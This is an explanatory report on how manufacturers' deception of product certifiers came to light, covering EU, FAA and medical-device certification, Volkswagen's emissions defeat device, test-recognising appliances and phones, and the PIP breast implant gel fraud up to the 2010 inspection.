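# How deliberate deception of product certifiers has actually been discovered

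## How products are certified, and what counts as deceiving the certifier

Product certification is a check, usually by someone other than the maker, that a product meets a legal or technical standard. Cars, airliners, medicines and heart valves all need it before they can go on sale. A certifier is any public or private body whose approval a product needs before or while it is on sale.

Manufacturers have sometimes won that approval by rigging tests, making up data, or keeping quiet about dangers they knew of. In the best-known cases, such as Volkswagen's diesel cars and the Theranos blood tests, the people who first exposed the cheating mostly worked for a university, a hospital, a newspaper, or the company itself, rather than for the certifier. Similarly, in the American accounting fraud cases that Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied, the people appointed to look for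 fraud revealed only a little over a third, according to *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Part of the reason is how certification works, which is quite different for cars, heart valves, airliners and wheelchairs.

### Four arrangements

A new car model in the European Union needs government type approval. An approval authority, a public body in one of the member states, certifies that the type of vehicle meets the technical requirements. The authority can designate a laboratory, called a technical service, to do the testing. Approval covers the type, so the government doesn't test each car. Instead, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for every car, stating that it matches the approved type. Even with government approval,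 then, the assurance that a car on sale matches the tested one depends largely on the manufacturer's statement. VDA, the German car industry's association, describes the older procedure as mainly testing prototypes before approval. In the 2018 reform, the European Union set out to make periodic audits of production mandatory, and member states must now also spot-check models already on the market.

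Heart valves are certified differently. The maker hires a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products such as medical devices against EU law. By December 2025 the member states had designated 51 of them under the current device rules, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The notified body reads the design file, audits the factory and issues certificates. The maker can then put the CE mark on the valve and sell it across the EU. Afssaps, the French health products agency, described the system under an earlier directive in its *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012). The maker could choose any notified body in Europe, and the notified body did not have to send its audit reports to the state unless the state asked. Once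 a device was on the market, the state could run its own laboratory tests and inspections if incident reports or market surveillance cast doubt on the product. Until then, the agency wrote, the system depended on "confidence, competence and transparency".

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, lets some manufacturers' employees do part of the approval work on its behalf, including a unit at Boeing. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the practice to the 1940s, when the agency's predecessor began to appoint individual designees. In the 1950s the industry grew faster than the agency's resources, and the agency began to authorise whole organisations. It also wanted to use manufacturers' knowledge, which is a serious argument for delegation because few outsiders understand an airliner as well as the people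 who designed it. By statute the FAA may delegate the examination, the testing, the inspection and even the issuing of the certificate.

These employees are in an awkward position because they act for the government but are paid by the company. According to an expert panel report that the FAA published in 2024, some members of Boeing's unit questioned whether they could report safety concerns without retaliation. The Senate Commerce Committee later wrote of "continued reports of undue pressure" on them. The FAA can take back delegated work, as it did with the final check of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In July 2026 it announced that Boeing could resume both checks, after the two had alternated weeks for months and reached similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*, Associated Press).

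Notified bodies and in-house units are both forms of delegated certification, in which a government leaves approval work to a private body or to the manufacturer's own staff.

By contrast, the maker of an ordinary wheelchair can certify it without outside review. Wheelchairs belong to Class I, the lowest risk class of medical device in the EU, and the makers of most Class I devices compile the technical file, declare that the product complies, and start selling. Authorities can examine the file or test the product later, so the first outside check may come years after the first sale, or never.

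### What a certifier sees, and who pays

The maker writes or chooses most of what a certifier sees. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, requires the maker to supply its quality manual, design data, test results and clinical evaluation. For the riskiest devices, the certifier, called a notified body, must carry out adequate tests or ask the maker to do so. The notified body then audits the company at least once every 12 months, normally by appointment.

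Some of the regulation's rules look like precautions against fraud. At least once every five years, the notified body must visit the maker unannounced and test devices or samples from the production process. It may test devices from the market as well, or instead. For the riskiest class, it should also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material the maker bought or produced matches the number of finished devices. A company that has swapped an approved material for a cheaper one will have bought too little of the approved one for the number of devices it made.

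These precautions are fairly recent. Earlier directives had already provided for unannounced visits, but the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) still noted an "absence of established practice" for them. It also called for the comparison of material quantities. *How do unannounced audits affect my company?*, from the British notified body BSI, dates the requirement for regular surprise visits to the first half of 2014. An implant maker in the 2000s could therefore reasonably expect to know when the auditors were coming.

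The Commission now wants to loosen the rules again. Under its December 2025 proposal, notified bodies would make unannounced visits only "for-cause", could replace site visits with remote audits, and would audit every two years where no safety issue had come up. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, defends the change, arguing that notified bodies could still visit unannounced where "genuinely needed" and could spend their time on the controls that catch real risks. This argument is reasonable for errors, because a faulty product tends to produce complaints and failed tests, which give cause for a visit. It is much weaker for fraud, because a manufacturer that hides its deception well gives no such cause. Officials, companies and notified bodies were still debating the proposal in September 2026, according to *Convergence* (2026), a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals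 Society (RAPS).

The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) requires a notified body to quote its price beforehand, including the typical cost of unannounced audits, and to warn the manufacturer if costs will exceed the estimate by more than 10%. The notified body has at most 120 days to audit a quality system and 90 to verify a product, although these periods can be paused several times while the manufacturer answers questions. It must also publish data on its costs and timing so that manufacturers can compare notified bodies. The Commission had good reason for these rules, because prices and delays varied widely and small companies suffered for it. But a notified body that investigates more thoroughly than its competitors will probably look slower and more expensive in the comparison.

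Some safeguards address the risk that an auditor might be tempted to overlook problems. A missed deadline is not grounds for refusing a certificate, but it does not oblige the notified body to grant one either. The European Parliament and Council require notified bodies to guarantee their staff's impartiality, and bar assessors from assessing a former employer for three years. A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The Commission's proposal would also let it set the notified bodies' fees, which could reduce price competition. These safeguards help less when an honest auditor sees only what the manufacturer has prepared.

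An honest manufacturer with a faulty product generally has the same interest as its certifier. It fills in its documents honestly, so a mistake shows up in them as a missing test, a sum that does not add up, or an instrument that nobody calibrated. Random sampling also works. If 5% of a factory's output is defective and an inspector picks 60 items at random, the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If a dishonest manufacturer picks the items instead, knowing which ones are defective, that chance falls to zero, even if the inspector asks for 600.

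Financial auditors work under a similar limit. According to an NBER digest, they must disclose fraud when they find it but have no duty to search for it. The digest also suggests that official investigators do badly because knowledge of a fraud is spread among people who come across it in their ordinary work, while investigators have to search for it from outside. This evidence concerns company accounts, but it seems likely to apply to factories too, where a storeman may soon notice a fraud that annual audits miss for years.

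### What counts as deception

In this report, deception means knowingly giving a certifier false or misleading information, or withholding information the maker knows it must disclose.

The word "knowingly" separates deception from honest error. A laboratory that misreads its instrument and reports the wrong strength for a steel beam has not deceived anyone. But if an engineer later discovers the mistake, and the managers decide to leave the wrong figure in the file when the company has a duty to correct it, they are deceiving the certifier from that day on. A certifier cannot tell the two situations apart by reading the file, and many disputes about intent depend on who in the company knew what and when.

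Staying silent about a change is deception only if the rules require the maker to report it, and those rules vary. Under the EU device regulation, a maker needs approval for a change to a high-risk device if the change could affect its safety or performance, but may not need it for other changes. The maker is the first to judge which kind of change it is, so a company that wants to avoid a review has an incentive to call the change minor. According to Afssaps, the older directive was stricter and required makers to declare any change beforehand, including changes to raw materials. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, notified bodies would sort changes into those that need approval, those that need only notification, and those that need neither. Not reporting the same new supplier could therefore be deception in one decade and legal in another. Designing a product to do well in a published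 test is also not deception in itself, and a good deal of engineering consists of doing this.

Regulatory capture is a different failure from deception. A captured regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees and accepts what it should question. It may already have the damaging facts in its files, or could get them by asking. Better instruments and surprise visits will not help much, because the problem is what the regulator does with the facts. In practice the two failures overlap, since a certifier that rarely asks questions is easier to mislead. Delegating certification work to a manufacturer's employees makes them even harder to tell apart. If an engineer in Boeing's unit knows of a flaw while acting for the FAA, and the agency's own staff do not, it is not obvious whether the FAA has been told.

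Deception itself takes a handful of forms, which leave different traces.

- A special test sample. The maker builds or picks an item for the test that differs from what customers get. Buying the product in a shop and testing that one can expose it.
- A product that recognises the test. It behaves well under test conditions and otherwise in normal use. In cars the name for this is a defeat device: hardware or software that reduces emission control in normal use while leaving it on in the official test. A shop-bought sample is no help, because every unit passes. Someone has to measure the product in ordinary use, or read the code.
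- Invented data. The company reports results of tests that nobody ran, or alters the results of tests that somebody did. Raw laboratory records may give this away, as may an independent repeat of the test.
- A hidden production line. Auditors see the approved process or material while the factory uses another for some or all of its output. Surprise visits and counts of raw material aim at this.
- A withheld finding. The company's own tests, complaints or accident reports show a danger, and it does not pass them on. There may be nothing false in the file at all, which makes this the hardest form to find by reading it. Outsiders usually need an employee who talks, or a court that can order the company to hand over its documents.

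### Three dates for every discovery

"When did it come out?" has no single answer for most deceptions, so it helps to date three stages separately.

First suspicion is the point when someone who was not party to the deception, which can include an honest employee, had a specific reason to doubt the product or its data. Proof is the point when somebody held evidence that would convince a competent outsider, such as a measurement, a chemical analysis, an internal document or a confession. Official action is the point when an authority used its powers, for instance by suspending a certificate, ordering a recall or bringing charges.

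The time between suspicion and proof gives some idea of how well the maker hid the deception, and the time between proof and official action gives some idea of how slowly the authorities moved. Official action can also come first, since an agency may pull a product from the market as a precaution well before anyone can prove that its maker lied. The date of first suspicion is the least reliable, because after a scandal many people remember having had doubts. An email or a complaint from the time is better evidence than a later interview.

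Each stage may have its own discoverer and its own detection route, which is the way the deception came to light: measurement, insider, injury, journalist, rival, court, legislature or regulator. Suppose a mechanic notices that a certain pump breaks too often, a university laboratory finds that the casing is not the approved alloy, and a safety agency then orders a recall. The mechanic, the laboratory and the agency could each fairly claim to have discovered the fraud. Any count of how often regulators catch cheating therefore depends heavily on which of them the person counting credits.

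## Volkswagen's diesels and other products that recognised a test: independent measurement

From late 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device in their software. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified the cars for the country and the California Air Resources Board certified them for California. Neither agency noticed anything wrong for more than five years. Engineers at West Virginia University, who had set out to show that diesel cars could be clean, were the first outsiders to measure the excess pollution. Consumer groups and product reviewers have caught makers of refrigerators, televisions and phones in much the same way, by measuring ordinary products under conditions the makers had not planned for.

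### How software can tell that a test is under way

In an emissions laboratory, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under its driven wheels. A driver follows a published second-by-second schedule of speeds while instruments sample the exhaust. American regulators use several schedules, and the basic one, FTP-75, imitates ordinary town driving. Another has high speeds and hard acceleration, and a third runs in hot conditions with the air conditioning on. Fixed schedules make results from different laboratories comparable and let regulators hold every maker to the same standard, but they also let any engineer look up how the car will be driven during the test.

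A modern car's computer already monitors most of what it needs to spot the test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice of violation, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and barometric pressure. During the test, the car runs on rollers, its speed follows a known curve and nobody turns the steering wheel.

Volkswagen described its software in the statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. If the driving matched a standard test schedule, the car ran in "dyno mode" and met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", with its emission controls much reduced. In 2006 the engineers' supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new limit and attract enough buyers. In the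 larger engines, which Audi developed, the cheat used less of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust, so the cars could have a smaller urea tank and a bigger boot, and go longer between services.

A portable analyser can measure a car's emissions on the road even if nobody knows that the software exists. The one the university used is a scaled-down laboratory instrument the size of a couple of shoeboxes, according to WVU Today, the university's news service. It runs off a small generator or a battery pack and measures the gases at the tailpipe while someone drives the car normally. The software leaves the car in street mode because the driver turns the steering wheel, the speed depends on the traffic, and the trip may last for hours.

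### Three diesels on the West Coast

The study began after the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times as much nitrogen oxide as European standards allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to test European diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. Clean results could show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, a set of slides by Thiruvengadam, one of the university's engineers, gives this as the purpose.

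The university proposed a budget of $193,662, with several options, and received $69,387. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the first contact came in November 2012 from representatives of Horiba, which made the analyser the team later used.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identified the cars only as Vehicles A, B and C. They were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The two Volkswagens were rental cars, according to Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen’s Diesel Deception* (2015). Before the tests, the engineers read each car's computer to look for faults in the engine or exhaust treatment and found none.

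Between March and May 2013 the team drove five routes: a motorway into Los Angeles, the city centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a hilly rural road towards Mount Baldy. They also drove the Passat about 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The Air Resources Board lent its certification laboratory in El Monte, where the two Volkswagens went through the standard test on rollers. The team also checked the portable analyser against the laboratory's instruments there, which later made it harder to blame the readings on the equipment.

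The limit for all three cars was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The table gives the results as multiples of that limit.

| Car | How it removes nitrogen oxides | On the rollers | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | A trap that stores them and breaks them down periodically | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea solution and a catalyst | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
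| BMW X5 | Urea solution and a catalyst | Not tested at El Monte | 1 or less, but about 10 on the hilly route |

Per kilometre, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers. Cold starts, which usually raise emissions, could not explain the gap, because the standard test includes one and the road tests started with a warm engine.

The Passat's results were more surprising because, according to Autoblog (2015), the team had expected it to be the cleanest of the three. It averaged six times the limit on the long trip to Seattle and back, but stayed below the limit when cruising at about 120 km/h on flat stretches. A tester who had driven only on a level motorway might therefore have found nothing wrong.

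The BMW showed that a European diesel could meet the American limit in most kinds of driving. It exceeded the limit about tenfold in the hills, though, so its common reputation as the car that passed is a little generous. The car also gave the team a comparison. If all three cars had done badly, the team would naturally have suspected the routes, the analyser or diesel technology in general.

The two Volkswagens' high emissions could still have had innocent explanations. The Jetta emitted between 19% and 90% more nitrogen oxides while burning soot out of its filter, and the engineers suggested a possible chemical reason. Other researchers had already shown that urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is too cool, as it often is in slow traffic. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone.

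### Sixteen months of explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the university's results in March 2014. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the office that dealt with American regulators, wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." By the end of April, according to the statement of facts, a task force had told a senior supervisor what the fines might be if regulators discovered the software. The university submitted its final report on 15 May 2014, and Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015.

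In May a one-page warning went into the weekend reading of the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, according to a New York Times reconstruction reprinted in the Qatar Tribune. Volkswagen does not dispute that he received the memo, but has argued that there is no proof he read it.

Alberto Ayala, a deputy executive officer at the Air Resources Board, found the report troubling enough to start an inquiry. Ayala's staff confirmed that something was wrong, using Volkswagens borrowed from owners, who got a fee and a replacement car. Officials there say they at first suspected a fault rather than wrongdoing, and wanted to identify the fault so that Volkswagen could fix it.

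This was a reasonable way to treat an honest manufacturer, but it meant that the Board spent about a year putting its questions to the people with most reason to mislead it. Volkswagen's representatives said that the Board had tested wrongly, air pressure had distorted the results, and the routes were inconsistent. Board staff also tried to solve the problem in their own laboratory, but "every time we kept on finding the same result", the Board's spokesman told Kim and Kerley (2015) in *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World*.

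On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen offered to update the engine software in its older diesels. The regulators accepted its assurance that this would solve the problem and let the 2015 models go on sale. The company announced the recall in December and eventually updated 280,000 cars.

After the update, those cars polluted somewhat less but still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update improved the cars, but it also made the software better at recognising tests. Two years earlier, parts of the exhaust system had begun to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and leaving the cars in dyno mode, which put more strain on the parts. They made the cars start in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when the software detected a test, using the angle of the steering wheel as an additional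 cue. A supervisor approved the steering-wheel function in April 2013, while the West Virginia team was still conducting its road tests.

The Board tested the updated cars in June 2015 to check the repair. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose after about 23 minutes of driving, one minute after the end of the standard schedule. It is hard to think of a mechanical fault that would begin just then. The Board asked to see the software code for both the old and the new models.

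By then the regulators were also refusing to approve the 2016 diesels. A carmaker in the United States needs a new certificate for every model year, so the certifier can stop sales without first proving a violation. Winterkorn and other managers met on 27 July to discuss the problem. According to the Department of Justice, management then told Schmidt to get the Board's approval for more cars without disclosing the cheating. On 5 August, at a conference in Michigan, Schmidt and a colleague spent two hours taking Ayala through a binder of technical data. About a week later the Board's engineers told Ayala that the data were nonsense and that only one explanation remained. Ayala recalls first hearing the words "defeat device" in that conversation.

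The confession followed within days, although accounts differ on where it was made. The New York Times reported that Volkswagen's head of emissions compliance in the United States approached Ayala at a conference on 18 August. According to the statement of facts, an unnamed employee confessed to the regulators in El Monte on 19 August, against instructions from supervisors in Germany. ProPublica describes this person as an engineer who could no longer tolerate the deceit. On 3 September a supervisor made the formal admission, but gave the false impression of having only just learned of the software. The EPA issued its public notice of violation on 18 September.

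Withholding approval was much less effective for the larger engines. In January 2015 the Board refused to certify the 2016 models with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi employees gave a misleading presentation on 24 March, and the Board approved the cars the next day. On 25 September, a week after the public notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices, and on 2 November it accused Volkswagen of cheating with the larger engines too. The company denied it that day. Less than three weeks later its representatives conceded that the software met the legal definition of a defeat device and had been in all the American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

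### An excess and an intention

The university's engineers found that two cars met the limit on the rollers but emitted many times more on the road. According to Thiruvengadam's slides, the centre "did not find any defeat devices", and data from three vehicles could not have identified one.

An excess of this kind can be legal. American rules let a manufacturer reduce emission control in some conditions, for instance to protect the engine, if it tells the regulators and justifies the need. An excess can also come from poor engineering. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) published an analysis of 15 diesel cars, including the three from West Virginia, based on 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), written for the US Congress a year later, states that the ICCT had found other diesels over the limit in real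 use, but that only Volkswagen had been accused of using defeat devices.

Regulators established intent, but they needed their legal powers to compel the company to answer questions, refuse certificates, and eventually bring in criminal investigators. The evidence that Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement is much more damning than any exhaust reading. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software was "pure" cycle-beating and that they could not use it in that form. That November a supervisor heard an explanation of the device, decided to go ahead with it, and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that showed how it worked. As the confession approached in 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

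Outside researchers can also find the mechanism, but the work is slow. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* describes a year-long investigation in which a team led by computer scientist Kirill Levchenko found the code that recognised the test and switched the emission controls on and off. Investigators still need emails and witnesses to establish who asked for such code and why, because the code shows only what the program does.

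The road tests of spring 2013 raised the first suspicion outside Volkswagen, more than four years after the first sales. Some engineers inside the company had objected to the software in the autumn of 2006, but nobody seems to have told a regulator until August 2015. Proof came that same month, from the analysis of the binder and then the confession. Official action is harder to date. Regulators refused to certify the 2016 models before they issued the notice of violation, and the refusal probably did more to make Volkswagen admit the deception, although the notice is the more obvious date.

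Before 2014, the certifiers kept repeating the kind of test that the software recognised. According to Yacobucci, carmakers had to test used cars and report the results to the EPA, which also tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. Neither check showed a problem with the Volkswagens. The agency already knew about defeat devices, which it had been finding since the 1970s. It had accused Volkswagen itself of using them in 1973 and had pursued several makers of truck engines over them in 1998.

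The California Air Resources Board's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, credited the university and the ICCT with raising the questions, and the two agencies with uncovering the software. That division of credit seems fair. Thiruvengadam similarly says that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and the Board "carried the torch".

### Refrigerators, televisions and phones

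In 2010, five years before the Volkswagen notice, the Australian consumer group Choice found that two LG refrigerators had a device that switched on an energy-saving mode when the room resembled a test laboratory. Australian refrigerators carry an energy label with a star rating, based on a standard test in a room with controlled conditions. In an ordinary kitchen, the two models used more electricity than their labels indicated. A refrigerator can easily detect the official test because it differs from normal use mainly in the room's conditions. LG agreed to compensate the buyers.

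The television case is less clear. In 2016 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, examined sets from Samsung, LG and Vizio. The US government's energy test used a ten-minute video clip with unusually frequent cuts between scenes. Some of the sets dimmed the screen when the picture changed quickly, which saved a lot of power during the clip but very little during ordinary programmes. Some also turned off their energy-saving features, with little or no warning, when the viewer changed the main picture setting, which the official test did not do. The NRDC estimated that the extra electricity would cost American households $1.2 billion over ten years.

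The NRDC accused the makers of exploiting the test but did not say that they had broken the law. Samsung had answered a similar charge in Europe the year before by saying that its dimming feature worked in homes as well as laboratories. This is a real defence as far as it goes, because a feature that responds to fast-moving pictures does not have to identify the test. But if engineers chose the feature because they knew the test clip, the label misleads buyers much as it would if the product had a defeat device. Outside measurements of power use cannot establish why the engineers chose it.

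Reviewers use benchmark programs to score the speed of phones, which no certifier checks. In 2013 the technology site AnandTech followed up a forum user's discovery about Samsung's Galaxy S4. In one version of the phone, the graphics chip ran at 532 megahertz in certain benchmarks and at no more than 480 in other demanding programs. Samsung replied that several of its own full-screen applications, such as the camera, could also use the higher speed, and that it had not meant to exaggerate the scores.

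Later that year another site, Ars Technica, tested the Galaxy Note 3 by renaming a well-known benchmark so that the phone no longer recognised it. The score fell, and since the program did the same work under both names, the name had to be the cause. In 2018 UL, which publishes a popular graphics benchmark, ran a similar test with a private version that phone makers had never seen. Some Huawei phones scored up to 47% higher on the public version, and UL removed them from its rankings. Huawei replied that its software adjusted performance to suit each application, and promised to let users turn on the fast mode themselves.

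The renamed benchmark is stronger evidence of deception than the road test of the Volkswagens, because a new name should not affect a phone's speed. A drive through Los Angeles differs from a laboratory test in many ways, including hills, weather and traffic, and Volkswagen could blame each of them for the results. The Board's most similar test was its retest in June 2015, when it kept the car running past the end of the test schedule and the emissions rose.

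### What an outside tester needs

None of these testers needed the maker's permission, because anyone could buy or rent the product. They all measured a quantity, such as grams of pollutant or units of electricity, that could be compared with an agreed standard or a published score. They also had instruments to measure it. The diesel tests needed portable analysers, which were scarce, but the West Virginia centre had a head start because it had developed an early mobile system for diesel trucks in the late 1990s. The phone testers used a free program with its name changed.

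Volkswagen did not pay for the test, which matters more than whether the tester has any industry ties. The West Virginia centre has industrial sponsors, and many of its former students work for vehicle manufacturers. But Volkswagen did not commission this study, choose the cars or have any say over publication.

The tester must also depart from the official procedure, which is difficult for a certifier because a manufacturer that fails an unpublished test can object, with some justification, that nobody told it what standard to meet. In September 2015 the EPA kept its published tests but warned manufacturers that they might face additional ones. A later settlement also required Volkswagen to test its own cars with portable analysers of the type used to expose its cheating, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. This is a useful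 check, but a road test with fixed and published rules could become as easy for a car to recognise as the laboratory test on rollers.

Well before 2014, Europe had the cars, the emissions limits, the analysers and a public research centre that had already measured the excess emissions. The centre's finding led to an argument about better tests, but it did not make any manufacturer explain its software. The Americans got an explanation because a certifier repeated the measurement, kept asking about it, and could keep the next year's cars off the market until it understood the result.

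## PIP breast implants: surgeons' reports, a tip-off and an inspection

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company that Jean-Claude Mas founded in 1991 on the French Mediterranean coast, sold silicone breast implants in 71 countries. For more than seven years it filled most of them with its own industrial gel instead of the medical gel that TÜV Rheinland, its German notified body, had approved. A chemist could have exposed the switch by analysing the gel from one of the ordinary models, much as the West Virginia engineers exposed Volkswagen's emissions by driving rented cars. But nobody did so until March 2010, after implants had ruptured in patients, an informant had supplied photographs of the raw materials, and French inspectors had found drums of them.

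### An industrial gel and thirteen audits

The approved gel came from the American company NuSil in two parts, which the implant maker had to mix three to one. The parts react to form a network that traps silicone oil and holds the gel together. According to Afssaps, the French health products agency, PIP's own gel was at least 90% unreactive oil, bought from distributors of industrial chemicals. PIP's staff thickened this oil with a second oil and added a little of a product that electronics companies use to protect components. They had no written procedure for mixing the gel. Laboratories later found that the ingredients had barely reacted and that the gel varied widely between batches.

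Criminal investigators established that PIP had used this gel from October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. After inspectors had found the materials, Mas said that PIP had always used the gel in its smooth and textured models.

TÜV visited PIP for 13 audits between October 1996 and January 2010. Six were after October 2002, and each time TÜV concluded that the quality system complied with the rules. The last audit ended seven weeks before the French inspectors arrived.

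PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved materials before they arrived. The company also deleted its purchases of these materials from its computerised records. TÜV has described its job as reviewing documents, questioning staff and following randomly chosen batches through the factory. These methods all depend on what the company's employees write down or say.

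PIP left one trace because it never falsified its records of buying the approved NuSil gel. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. The auditors checked the purchasing department at their visits between November 2004 and February 2009, and some told investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things they looked at.

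TÜV replied in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many raw materials, including other NuSil products, and made several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to isolate the right orders and allow for old stock and cancelled deliveries. This is a fair explanation for missing a shortfall of, say, 10%, but a much less convincing one for missing a year with no purchases at all.

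### Earlier warnings about the company

French officials had first inspected PIP in 1996, after anonymous letters and faxes accused it of concealing incidents and recalls. They found that PIP often just recorded or stored returned implants without working out why they had failed, and that it had reported no incidents to the authorities. The health ministry briefly suspended PIP's saline implants over a risk of rupture.

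In May 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the factory because PIP wanted to keep selling saline implants in America. The following month it sent PIP a warning letter about poor manufacturing practice. The French authorities did not know about the letter. In September 2001 PIP sent Afssaps a fax describing its American business that mentioned neither the inspection nor the letter.

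Afssaps inspected PIP in June 2001, two months after allowing the company's silicone implants onto the French market. The inspectors found weak controls on raw materials and one batch in which PIP had mixed the two parts of the NuSil gel at 2.7 to one. PIP blamed a weighing error and recalled the batch. In August the Australian regulator complained to Afssaps about PIP's poor answers to its questions and suspected a problem with the company's quality system. In December Afssaps recorded all the deviations as resolved, and its inspectors did not return for more than eight years. The agency had five to nine full-time inspectors for several thousand device companies and left routine oversight to TÜV.

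If the gel fraud did begin in October 2002, none of these inspectors could have found it, because it had not started. The laboratory tests that Afssaps completed in 2003 found only NuSil gel in PIP's implants, but they may also have been too early, because Afssaps had asked PIP for the samples in June 2001. Even after the fraud began, PIP could have passed such a test by sending implants with the right filling.

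### Surgeons, ruptures and missing reports

Surgeons in France must report serious incidents with medical devices to the national regulator. Afssaps, the regulator at the time, later counted their reports about PIP's silicone implants by year. Its successor, ANSM, published the company's French sales in *PIP Breast Implants* (2013).

| Year | PIP silicone implants sold in France | Surgeons' reports to the agency |
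|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7,460 | 9 |
| 2006 | 7,929 | 6 |
| 2007 | 8,042 | 8 |
| 2008 | 7,251 | 34 |
| 2009 | 5,640 | 41 |

In these figures the problem starts in 2008, but PIP's sales staff had noticed it earlier. *French breast implant scandal*, de Pracontal's investigation for the news site Mediapart, quotes internal sales reports in which staff complained of increasingly frequent ruptures from May 2006. In 2007 one salesperson, who had been warning management for two years, expected about 100 ruptures by the end of the year and predicted that the agency would one day find the reports strange. The agency received eight reports that year, five of them about ruptures. The 100 was only a forecast, but the size of the gap suggests that most failures were never reported to the agency.

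Some surgeons began to suspect the gel as well as the shell. Early in 2007, Maurice Félix, who worked at a Marseille clinic that was one of PIP's biggest customers, questioned whether the gel held together properly. In November 2008 his colleague Christian Marinetti emailed the agency to ask for a chemical analysis of the gel. The analysis would probably have shown whether their suspicions were right, but Marinetti got no answer. PIP paid €42,000 to take back the clinic's stock.

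In March 2009 a third surgeon at the clinic, Richard Abs, came close to describing the fraud. Abs had learned that grades of silicone varied widely in price, and wondered whether this explained the inflammation after ruptures. When a PIP salesperson pointed to the company's rigorous inspections, Abs replied that a company could show inspectors proper files and samples and then behave differently. Abs asked the salesperson to keep the conversation private.

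A ruptured implant is weak evidence of fraud, because implants also break through age, accidents or a slip of the surgeon's instrument. Someone has to compare brands to see that one is unusual. In April 2009 Afssaps staff showed the agency's scientific board a summary that combined all brands of silicone implant. Incidents had stayed at about 0.5% of sales for three years. Only about 6% of French women with silicone implants had ones made by PIP, so even a steep rise in PIP failures would hardly have changed the combined rate. An internal paper in August covered PIP separately and reported more ruptures since 2008, but described the rate as similar to that of other makers.

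Injury reports also miss damage that nobody can see. By the end of 2012, surgeons had removed PIP implants as a precaution from 10,900 women in France who had no earlier sign of trouble. They found that an implant had ruptured, leaked or otherwise failed in 1,603 of these women.

### The photographs and the inspection

In a registered letter to Afssaps on 26 October 2009, a surgeon, evidently Marinetti, listed 13 destroyed implants and pointed out that the agency had not answered the email of November 2008. On 26 November 2009, a member of the national committee on device safety passed the agency a tip-off with photographs of containers of raw materials that were not NuSil's. One container was labelled with PIP's name and town. Mediapart describes the tip-off as an anonymous letter.

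In December a breast surgeon in Paris also told the agency's director-general about unusually early ruptures. Afssaps summoned PIP to a meeting on 18 December and asked where its raw materials came from. PIP attributed the rise in incidents to higher sales. In France, at least, its annual sales had fallen for two years, although the number of implants in women's bodies was still growing. In January PIP sent documents that mentioned only NuSil gel. In February Afssaps staff found that some of the information did not match, and on 1 March they asked the inspection unit to visit PIP as soon as possible.

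The unit gave PIP five days' notice. Afssaps explains that the unit did not yet suspect fraud and wanted to find out why the implants were breaking. But the agency had held the photographs for more than three months, and the inspector received one of them only on 15 March, the day before the visit.

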